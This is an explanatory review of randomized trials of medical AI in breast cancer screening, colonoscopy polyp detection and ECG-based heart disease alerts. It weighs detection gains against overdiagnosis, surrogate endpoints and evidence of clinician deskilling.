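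Other cancers were invisible at the time of screening and grew quickly afterward. Neither radiologists nor AI could have found them on the image, and they may include many of the deadliest. Even when AI catches a cancer that would otherwise have surfaced eight months later, it saves the patient's life only if treatment works better for being started earlier. The cancer might have been curable at either time, or it might already have spread when AI found it.

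Women with interval cancers die of breast cancer more often than women whose cancers were found at screening. But lead-time bias and length bias exaggerate that gap, so it cannot be used to calculate how many deaths a fall in interval cancers would prevent. There seems to be no set of trials large enough to measure directly how a fall in interval cancers affects deaths.

Screening can detect more cancers without much reducing interval cancers, as happened in the switch from film to digital mammography. Farber and colleagues (2021) pooled 24 studies of the switch and found that digital mammography detected about 0.5 more cancers per 1,000 screenings, but the interval cancer rate hardly changed. Few of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found before the next screening round.

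UK screening figures allow a crude estimate of the number of deaths at stake. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites Cambridge University as saying that about 2.1 million women a year have breast screening in the UK and that it prevents about 1,300 deaths. Slightly under 1% of the mammograms show signs of cancer, so screening prevents roughly one death for every 15 cancers found. MASAI's AI group had about 76 more screen-detected cancers than the other group. If finding these cancers were as beneficial as finding the average one, it would prevent about five deaths among 53,000 women, spread over many years. The real number is probably lower, because the next round of screening would have caught some of these cancers in time. A trial of MASAI's size could not distinguish a difference of five deaths from chance.

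### Were the extra cancers dangerous?

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% sounds like proof that radiologists missed fewer dangerous cancers. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because of how researchers calculate sensitivity in screening. They divide the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers:

- With AI support: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Standard reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

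Suppose AI had prevented no interval cancers and all 76 additional cancers were harmless. Sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared without any patient benefiting.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared later. Even at the favorable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 33. So most of the additional cancers would probably have caused no symptoms for at least two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, perhaps larger and harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm.

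Hernström and colleagues (2025) classified 53 of the 76 additional cancers as invasive and 23 as in situ. In situ cancers are abnormal cells that have not spread beyond where they began, usually a milk duct, and many never will. The additional invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening is meant to find cancers like these, but slow-growing, harmless cancers have the same features.

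Estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening generally do not help much because they vary so widely. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports published estimates from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method. Sánchez notes that none of the three MASAI analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths as an endpoint. The most useful next step would be to count the cancers found in each group at the following screening round, because a lasting gap would point to overdiagnosis.

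### PRAIM, a larger but weaker study

The PRAIM study evaluated a different program, Vara MG, in Germany's national screening service, which invites women aged 50 to 69. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

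Vara MG tags examinations that look clearly normal, which made up 57% of the total. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones, which raises an alert only after the radiologist has read the examination without help and judged it normal. This order makes it harder for the radiologist to simply defer to the software.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women called back was about the same in both groups. These figures are adjusted, and the adjustment matters a great deal because the radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer.

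Some radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklists. They read those examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked features they wanted for suspicious cases. The control group therefore had a disproportionate share of suspicious mammograms, which made AI look worse than it was. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis to give more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, given who read them and how the AI had tagged them.

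Without the adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 7%, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the statistical correction. The correction is reasonable, and the result held in many alternative analyses. In one check, the researchers analyzed a placebo intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8%. They took this to mean that no bias was left, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so substantial bias could remain.

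The safety-net alerts provide more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women involved turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but in a program with two readers, the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists in the AI group also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

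PRAIM gives more reason than MASAI to worry about overdiagnosis. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, whose detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also had more low-grade invasive cancers and fewer high-grade ones. Reading a mammogram with AI cannot prevent an aggressive tumor that is already there, so the lower number of high-grade cancers is more likely due to chance, missed cancers or a remaining imbalance between the groups.

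Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on interval cancers would become clear only after two or three years of follow-up, but they still call for "urgent efforts" to bring AI into screening guidelines. The case for this rests mainly on detection and saved time, since PRAIM alone cannot show whether women are better off.

### Using AI to decide who needs an MRI

In MASAI and PRAIM, AI helped radiologists find cancers on mammograms. ScreenTrustMRI, published in *The Lancet* on November 30, 2026, used AI to identify women who probably needed more than a mammogram. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds cancers that mammograms miss, but it is too expensive and slow to offer to everyone.

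A program called AISmartDensity analyzed the mammograms of 59,810 women at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Radiologists had judged all the mammograms normal. The program rated 4,555 of the women (7.6%) as at high risk of a hidden cancer, Gudmundsson (2026) reports in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*. Of these, 1,315 took part in the randomized part of the study. Half were offered an MRI in addition to their mammograms, and the others continued with ordinary screening.

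The researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted the cancers detected late. They classed a cancer as late if it appeared between screenings, was invasive and larger than 15 millimeters, or had spread to the lymph nodes. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening?*, reports late-detection rates of 26.1 per 1,000 women without the additional MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. Fredrik Strand, who led the study, said the team had not expected such a dramatic effect.

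At those rates, hospitals would have to offer an MRI to about 47 high-risk women to avoid one late detection, which compares well with most screening. But if the two groups were about equal in size, the rates correspond to only about 17 women in one group and 3 in the other. The benefit seems real, but its size is uncertain, and a repeat of the trial might find a threefold or a tenfold difference.

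The trial took women with high AI scores and randomly assigned who would be offered an MRI. It therefore tested MRI in women chosen by AI and did not compare AI with other ways of choosing them. There is good indirect evidence that choosing women by AI score was useful, since women rated as low-risk had just under 3 late detections per 1,000, about a ninth of the rate in high-risk women who had no MRI.

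An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, offered MRI to women with extremely dense breast tissue, which can hide tumors on a mammogram. Hall reports that MRI reduced interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI, compared with 4.1 in DENSE. The DENSE figure seems to compare women who had the scan with women who declined it. Wang and colleagues cite the randomized comparison, in which interval cancers fell from about 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000. By either comparison, the benefit was much larger in ScreenTrustMRI's AI-selected group. In DENSE, about 80 in every 1,000 MRI screenings led to a false alarm.

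Gudmundsson notes that longer follow-up is needed to see whether earlier detection reduces deaths, and that AISmartDensity is still a research tool without regulatory approval. The study took place at a single hospital, and according to *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди* (Хусаинов, 2026), two of the study's authors co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging. Late detection is also a surrogate outcome. Of the three studies, though, this one has the clearest route to better health, because the AI result leads to a different examination, not just a second look at the same image.

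### What EDITH will measure

The largest trial so far began in Cambridgeshire on November 23, 2026. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) has £10 million in public funding and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). About 30 screening centers will take part. University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says they will be in all four UK nations, though the first ones registered are all in England.

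The design is set out in ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry. Chance decides how each center reads the mammograms from a given clinic day, so all the women who attend on that day are in the same group. There are three groups:

- Two human experts read each mammogram, as they do now.
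- One human expert reads the mammogram, and AI then acts as the second reader.
- AI reads the mammogram first. One expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer, and two read those with a high likelihood.

Each center will use one AI product, also chosen at random from those approved for the trial. The results should therefore provide some evidence about AI reading in general, whereas MASAI tested one product in one country. At least one expert will still look at every mammogram.

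EDITH's two primary endpoints are whether AI leads to at least one more cancer found per 1,000 women, a target taken from MASAI, and whether it leads to no more than two additional call-backs per 1,000. Interval cancers are a secondary endpoint, counted over three years because the UK screens women every three years. Neither the primary nor the secondary endpoints include deaths.

The main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. It could show that AI finds more cancers but not whether those cancers would have caused harm, and the National Health Service may face pressure to decide whether to adopt AI at that point. The results on interval cancers are unlikely before about 2032. They should be worth waiting for, because each group will have some 220,000 women, about four times as many as in MASAI, so the estimate should be roughly twice as precise. The team also plans to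 count the cancers found at each woman's next screening, and comparing those counts between the groups could reveal overdiagnosis.

### One reader or two

None of these European results transfers directly to the United States, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. In Sweden, AI saved work mostly by removing the second reader. An American clinic would instead add AI to its single radiologist's reading, much as it once did with CAD.

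AI might improve detection more in the United States than in Europe, because a lone radiologist has nobody to catch a mistake. But American radiologists already call back 10–12% of women at each round, as Wang and colleagues report, compared with about 3–7% in organized European programs. They may therefore have fewer visible cancers left to find. Nearly half of American women have at least one false alarm over ten years of screening, and software that led radiologists to call back even more women could do real harm. Software that gave them the confidence to call back fewer would be a considerable benefit, even if it found no additional cancers.

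American guidelines recommend a mammogram every one or two years, which gives cancers less time to surface between screenings than in the UK. AI may therefore prevent fewer interval cancers in the US.

The Pragmatic Randomized Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Screening Mammography (PRISM) is meant to settle some of this. Researchers at the University of California's Los Angeles and Davis campuses lead it, with $16 million from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a nonprofit funder. The trial randomly assigns each mammogram to a radiologist working alone or with Transpara, and the radiologist makes the final decision either way. The team will compare how many cancers the radiologists find and how many women they call back unnecessarily, and will ask patients and radiologists what they think of the software. Those measures would be enough to reveal another failure like CAD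 before clinics have spent a decade paying for it. If radiologists in PRISM find more cancers with AI, American doctors will still need other evidence to judge whether finding those cancers prevents deaths.

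## Does AI that finds more polyps prevent colorectal cancer?

Polyp-detection software may prevent some cancers, but no published trial seems to have measured this. Researchers have tested it in more than 40 randomized trials, so it is one of the best-studied kinds of medical AI. Doctors in these trials usually found more precancerous polyps with the software than without it. But most of the additional polyps were very small, and polyps that small seldom turn into cancer.

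During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large intestine to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Most colorectal cancers develop over many years from adenomas, the precancerous kind of polyp. The doctor can usually remove an adenoma on the spot, so colonoscopy can prevent cancer, whereas mammography can only find it earlier. Prompt removal also means fewer things can go wrong between detection and treatment. The main uncertainty is whether the adenomas that doctors find only with AI would ever have harmed the patient.

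### A green box on live video

GI Genius, made by Cosmo Artificial Intelligence, was the first AI device the FDA authorized for finding polyps. It runs each frame of the camera's video through a neural network and sends the picture to the doctor's screen. When the network detects a possible polyp, the device draws a green box around it and plays a short, quiet sound, according to the FDA. The device does not indicate whether the growth is precancerous or harmless. The doctor decides whether to look more closely, take a sample or remove the growth.

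The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *GI Genius*, describes a test on 150 stored videos that contained 338 polyps. The software marked all but one of the polyps in at least one frame, and it marked 82% of them before the average expert noticed them. It also drew about 156 false boxes per examination, but only about 10 of these lasted longer than half a second. A doctor can usually dismiss a false box at a glance, so it does less harm than a false alarm on a mammogram, which brings a woman back for more tests.

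The FDA also had a randomized trial from three Italian hospitals, in which six doctors examined 700 patients. Its main analysis covered the 263 patients at low risk of cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 55.1% of the patients they examined with GI Genius and 42.0% of those they examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for this 13-point difference ran from about 0 to 23 points, so the difference was only just distinguishable from chance.

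The FDA authorized GI Genius through the De Novo pathway on April 9, 2021. The agency's reviewers thought that better adenoma detection might mean less cancer, but wrote that "this would need to be confirmed in further clinical trials". They were also unsure how the device would perform with other doctors and more diverse patients, and whether doctors would come to rely on it too much.

Later products of this kind can go through 510(k), but the Federal Register order (2023) requires their makers to test how well the products detect growths, evaluate all adverse events, and include a label warning against overreliance. It does not require trials that would confirm an effect on cancer.

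### More adenomas, but mostly small ones

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In the Italian trial, among 685 patients of all risk levels, the rate was 54.8% with GI Genius and 40.4% without it, according to the published results, which Sánchez summarizes. In a trial of another program with 1,058 patients, the rate was 29.1% with the program and 20.3% without it.

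Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, give the results of a review that pooled 44 randomized trials with more than 30,000 patients:

| Per 100 colonoscopies | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 37 | 45 |
| Adenomas found | 65 | 87 |
| Advanced adenomas found | 12 | 13 |
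| Patients with at least one harmless polyp | 29 | 34 |

Advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, are at least 10 millimeters across or look more dangerous under the microscope. With AI, doctors found 22 more adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, but only about one more advanced adenoma, with a confidence interval from one fewer to two more. The gain was small but clearer in the share of patients who had either an advanced adenoma or an advanced serrated lesion, another kind of growth that can become cancer. With AI, doctors found at least one of these in 12.7% of patients, compared with 11.5% without it.

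The Italian trial shows a similar pattern by size. The share of patients with an adenoma of 5 millimeters or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 millimeters rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Large polyps are easier for doctors to see, so the software helps less in finding them.

In six trials that measured the miss rate, doctors overlooked about 35% of adenomas in an ordinary colonoscopy and 16% with AI. The additional adenomas found with AI are therefore real, and the software works as intended.

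Doctors using AI also remove more polyps that could never have become cancer. In an earlier analysis of 21 trials, reported by MDedge, doctors removed 0.52 such polyps per colonoscopy with AI and 0.34 without it. Removing a polyp carries a small risk of bleeding or a hole in the bowel, but the trials did not find more of these injuries with AI.

### Smaller gains in recent trials

The increase in adenoma detection seems to be smaller than the first GI Genius trial suggested. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, published in March 2026, compared products by pooling 48 randomized trials with 38,986 patients. GI Genius raised the adenoma detection rate by a relative 15% (95% credible interval 8% to 22%), about half the 30% in the Italian trial. The estimates for two competing products were 18% and 26%, but their intervals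 overlap with GI Genius's, so it is unclear whether either is better.

Three recent randomized trials found small or uncertain gains:

| Trial | Patients | Adenoma detection rate without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private practices | 914 | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Screening, 2023–2025 | 1,373 | 53.9% | 54.7% |
| Taiwan, 2022–2024 | 1,356 | 53% | 59% |

The first, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, involved ten doctors who each had more than ten years of experience. The second, in the collection *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, involved doctors who already found adenomas in more than half of their patients, which may have left little for the software to add. They did find sessile serrated lesions in more patients with AI (9.0%) than without it (6.0%). These growths are flat and hard to see, and some become cancer, but the adenoma detection rate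 does not include them. If other trials confirm this result, the rate may understate what the software can do for patients.

One report of the Taiwanese trial overstated its result. 趙 (2026), in *多花不到1分鐘！台大證實「AI輔助大腸鏡」提升腺瘤偵測率*, reports that the trial confirmed an improvement in adenoma detection, from 57% to 65%, in people whose stool test had found hidden blood. But Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, describe that subgroup analysis as exploratory. In the trial as a whole, they established only that AI was non-inferior. Very small adenomas accounted for the gain in the subgroup, and patients had to return sooner for another colonoscopy because these were found. Doctors removed harmless tissue about equally often with and without AI, so the software does not inevitably lead to more unnecessary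 removals.

Results from routine practice are similar. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers about 17,600 colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when they used AI and 27.3% when they did not. The rates for advanced adenomas were nearly the same, at 5.6% with AI and 5.7% without it. The study was not randomized, so the patients in the two groups may have differed.

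The doctors in all these trials nearly always knew when the software was on, which is one reason to be careful with the results. Some may have searched harder because of it, and others less hard because they trusted the boxes it drew around possible polyps.

### Why researchers count adenomas

Trials use the adenoma detection rate as a surrogate for cancer because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get cancer later. In 2014 Corley and colleagues published a study of 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 American doctors, whose detection rates ranged from 7% to 53%. For each additional percentage point in a doctor's rate, patients had about a 3% lower risk of being diagnosed with colorectal cancer before their next colonoscopy was due (an interval cancer).

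If the same relationship held for AI, the 8-point gain in the pooled trials would reduce these cancers by about 22% (0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78). But it may not hold, because the study compared doctors with each other, and doctors who find more adenomas probably differ in other ways too.

Suppose Dr. A finds adenomas in 30% of patients and Dr. B in 38%. Dr. B may withdraw the camera more slowly, wash away residue, look behind every fold and take care to remove each polyp completely. All these habits could prevent cancer, and most also raise the detection rate. The software could raise Dr. A's rate to 38% without changing Dr. A's habits. It cannot mark a polyp behind a fold that Dr. A never looks behind, because that area does not appear on the video.

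The additional adenomas may also differ. Dr. B's careful search should find some large or flat growths that Dr. A would miss, while the software mostly adds small ones. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* likewise notes that the rise in detection in the trials may consist mainly of tiny polyps, which are less likely to become cancer. If detection rate were a valid surrogate, two groups with the same rate would have the same risk of cancer, but these differences mean they may not.

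Better evidence comes from a 2017 study by Kaminski and colleagues of 294 doctors in Poland's screening program. Patients whose doctors had raised their detection rates had a 37% lower risk of interval cancer than patients whose doctors had not. The FDA's reviewers cited this study when they authorized GI Genius. The study rules out the explanation that some doctors are better than others throughout their careers. But a doctor who improves through training or feedback probably searches more carefully in general, so the study does not show what happens when only the software changes.

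Not all small adenomas are harmless. Han-Mo Chiu, one of the Taiwanese researchers, argues that even a small adenoma is more likely to have advanced changes in someone with a positive stool test. Because adenomas usually take many years to become cancer, removing small ones could have a benefit that appears only after a decade or more.

### The estimated effect on cancers and deaths

None of the 44 pooled trials measured colorectal cancer or deaths from it, and the 2026 trials described above did not provide those data either. This is because even a large trial could miss a benefit. With 10,000 patients in each group, there might be about 82 cancers without AI and 71 with it after ten years, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

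Those expected numbers come from a computer model. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, simulated 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 who had one screening colonoscopy with or without AI. Bretthauer and colleagues give these results for each 10,000 people over ten years:

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
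|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People who need surveillance colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

Surveillance colonoscopies are the repeat examinations that doctors recommend after finding polyps. By these estimates, about 58 more people would need surveillance for each cancer prevented, and more than 300 for each death prevented. The additional surveillance is nearly certain because it follows from finding more adenomas, but the benefit is much less certain, and the intervals include possible harm.

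The model assumes that a higher detection rate prevents cancer, so it cannot test whether AI does. The size of that effect comes from an observational study of doctors, similar to the studies described above. If the small adenomas found by software are less likely to become cancer than those a careful doctor finds, the true benefit is smaller than 11 cancers prevented per 10,000 people.

Hassan and colleagues also modeled colonoscopy after a positive stool test, the screening method many European programs use. These patients have a much higher risk of cancer, yet AI prevented only about 5 cancers per 10,000 of them, lowering the expected number from 582 to 577. It added only about 82 people to surveillance, because more than half needed it anyway. AI therefore added fewer people to surveillance for each cancer prevented than it did in ordinary colonoscopy screening.

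An earlier American model predicted a much larger benefit. According to *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, Thiruvengadam and colleagues estimated in 2023 that AI would prevent 79 cancers and 34 deaths per 10,000 people and save money. They simulated repeated colonoscopies from age 45 and followed people until death or age 100, so small adenomas had much longer to become cancer and the software could help at several colonoscopies. The ten-year model may therefore well miss some of the benefit. But the American model also relies on the assumption that more detection means less cancer, and any error in that assumption has more time to build up over a lifetime than over ten years.

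### Three panels and three answers

In 2025, three expert groups published different advice based on largely the same evidence. A panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ* suggested against routine use of the software, the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy suggested using it. The AGA and the BMJ group had collaborated on the evidence review (The Hospitalist, 2025).

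The case against routine use is that the benefits are small and very uncertain, while many patients will certainly have more colonoscopies, more worry and more treatment for polyps that would never have harmed them. The BMJ panel, which included three patients as well as doctors and research methodologists, called its recommendation weak, meaning well-informed patients could reasonably choose differently.

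The European society's panel used the BMJ group's evidence and voted 13 to 6 in favor of the software, but called its recommendation weak. The majority thought people who have already decided to have a colonoscopy would care more about a possible reduction in cancer than about additional check-ups. The European advice covers only screening and surveillance, whereas the BMJ panel also considered patients with symptoms. None of the European panel's voting members had a financial interest in the software, but all were specialists in the field, who may value finding polyps more than patients do.

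The two panels disagreed mainly about what patients want. Bretthauer and colleagues write that the BMJ panel found no studies of patients' preferences about the software, so both panels had to infer them. Researchers could fill this gap quickly and cheaply, without waiting ten years for cancers to develop, by showing people the figures in the table above and asking which examination they would choose.

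AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* explains that the panel regarded adenoma detection as an important surrogate but had very low certainty about the software's effect on cancers and deaths. The panel asked for studies of advanced adenomas and sessile serrated lesions, and of how the software would affect patients' access to colonoscopy. Access matters where waiting lists are long, because each additional surveillance examination takes an appointment that could go to someone with symptoms.

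Shahnaz Sultan, one of the guideline's authors, said in a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025) that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions" and that doctors need a later version that finds the difficult ones. That criticism seems a little harsh, given how many adenomas doctors miss without help. The AGA is also less neutral than its official position suggests, since another of its pages encourages doctors to start using the software as it improves, though it says they need not feel obliged to. The AGA planned to update the guideline within one to two years.

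An Asia-Pacific group had been more enthusiastic. In *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening*, its members overwhelmingly accepted that the software improves adenoma detection, but that statement does not address cancer. They met in December 2023, before the European model was available.

### Do doctors lose skill when the software is off?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the FDA's concern about overreliance. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers began using AI for some of their colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate in these unassisted colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence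 interval 1.6 to 10.5), as HMP Global Learning Network reports. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop may have happened because doctors who get used to the green boxes search less actively without them. If so, it could matter more to patients than an equal rise from software, because a doctor who searches less carefully may miss large polyps as well as small ones.

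But the study was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centers introduced AI (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). With that much more work, doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger in centers with higher starting rates, which they took as a sign that even skilled doctors are affected. But chance could produce the same pattern, because a center with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

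A Norwegian study from June 2026 did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with GI Genius, and then without it again. The researchers counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

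| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, most of the gain disappeared when the software was switched off, so these doctors seem neither to have learned from it nor to have lost skill. The experienced doctors did about equally well in all three periods.

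The Norwegian study is larger and was planned in advance, but it does not refute the Polish one. Neither study was randomized, and three of the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, which the Polish study included if they were adenomas. Doctors who had stopped noticing only the smallest polyps would therefore look worse in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one, and their patients might not be much worse off. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, and then have all of them work without it.

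## Does AI that finds hidden heart disease help patients?

AI that finds hidden heart disease may help patients who are already seriously ill. In a Taiwanese trial of nearly 16,000 hospital patients, fewer died when an AI program warned their doctors about worrying heart tracings, but nobody seems to have repeated the result. Most other trials have measured only how many people received a diagnosis. Heart devices are useful for comparing trials that measure deaths with trials that measure diagnoses, because 12 of the 126 cardiovascular devices in Abulibdeh and colleagues' count had a linked trial, a far higher share than in radiology.

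These trials mostly concern two conditions that can go unnoticed for years. One is a weak heart muscle, which doctors measure by the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat (normally somewhat more than half). The other is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke.

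### Weak hearts on ordinary ECGs

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. ECGs are quick and cheap, so doctors order them for many reasons, but they need an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan, to see how well the heart pumps. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic trained a neural network on ECGs from patients who had also had an echocardiogram. The network learned to detect weak pumping from ECG patterns that cardiologists cannot reliably see.

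The EAGLE trial tested this program at 45 primary care sites, in 22,641 adults who had an ECG and no known heart failure. It randomly assigned 120 care teams to receive the program's results or not. When the program flagged a patient, it emailed the clinician to suggest an echocardiogram. Clinicians who neither ordered one nor explained why not got a reminder, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*.

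Clinicians newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the program and 1.6% without it, as Taj and colleagues report (odds ratio 1.32, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61). That is about five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The program flagged 6% of patients in both groups, but only the clinicians in one group saw the flags:

| Per 100 flagged patients | Clinicians not told | Clinicians told |
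|---|---|---|
| Had an echocardiogram | 38 | 50 |
| Newly diagnosed with a low ejection fraction | 15 | 20 |

Even with reminders, about half of the flagged patients did not have the scan that could confirm the result.

EAGLE did not measure whether diagnosis helped patients, but the existence of effective drugs gives some reason to expect a benefit. In a 1992 trial by Yusuf and colleagues, people with an ejection fraction of 35% or less and no heart failure took either enalapril or a placebo. Over about three years, 21% of the enalapril group and 30% of the placebo group developed heart failure, though deaths did not clearly fall. If all five of the additional patients diagnosed per 1,000 in EAGLE had ejection fractions that low and took enalapril, about one in every 2,100 people tested would avoid heart failure over three years. But EAGLE counted any ejection fraction up to 50%, so many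 of its patients had milder weakness and would probably benefit less. Newer drugs may do more than enalapril.

Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the trial's data to model long-term costs and health in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. Mayo Clinic reports a cost of $27,858 per quality-adjusted life year (the equivalent of one year in full health), which would be good value by usual American standards. But the health gains are model estimates, because nobody followed the trial's patients long enough to observe them.

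The program had no FDA authorization during the trial, which began in August 2019. Anumana, a company Mayo helped found, received FDA clearance in 2023 for a program based on Mayo's work.

### The Taiwanese trial that counted deaths

Lin and colleagues (2024) made death their primary endpoint. Their program used a patient's ECG to estimate the risk of dying soon. They randomly assigned 15,965 patients of 39 doctors at two Taiwanese hospitals to ordinary care or to care in which the doctor received the program's report, plus a warning message if the risk was high.

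Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the ordinary-care group died, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients in favor of the alerts. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in the two groups, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the result was only just statistically significant.

Almost all the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs. This makes the result more believable, because doctors received warnings only about these patients, and a difference produced entirely by chance could just as easily have appeared among the others. The cardiologist Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, puts the benefit at about seven fewer deaths for every 100 high-risk patients and calls the trial a major milestone.

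Taj and colleagues rated the trial at low risk of bias, but *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* notes that several of the researchers declared financial interests in the ECG system. The FDA appears never to have authorized the alert.

### How could a warning prevent deaths?

The alert included no diagnosis or recommended action, so any benefit most likely came from doctors looking at patients again and moving some to intensive care. Staff there watch patients constantly and can treat a dangerous rhythm, a failing heart or a worsening infection before the patient collapses. Topol writes that the alert typically led to such a transfer, and HCPLive (2024) reports that high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care than those in the other group.

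The causes of death only partly fit this account. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group and 2.4% in the ordinary-care group died of heart problems. That difference of about two percentage points is less than a third of the total seven-point reduction in deaths, so if the alert worked, most of the patients it saved would otherwise have died of something else. A second look may help whatever the illness is, and chance may also have made the effect look larger than it was. The fall of more than 90% in cardiac deaths is hard to believe in full, and it is based on very few deaths (hazard ratio 0.07, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.56).

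The difference between the two groups may overstate the alert's benefit, because both groups were in the same hospitals at the same time and shared intensive care beds. If patients with alerts took beds that would otherwise have gone to patients without alerts, some of the difference came from moving care from one group to the other, and a hospital that switched on the alert for everyone would gain less. The difference could also understate the benefit if doctors learned from the alerts what to look for and then took better care of all their patients.

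### Has anyone repeated the result?

In the closest attempt, several of the same researchers tested something different, an alert for a weak heart (low ejection fraction), in 13,631 patients at a Taipei hospital (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*). Doctors found the condition in 1.5% of patients with the alert and 1.1% without it. Death rates within 30 days were about equal, at 4.3% and 4.5% (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17).

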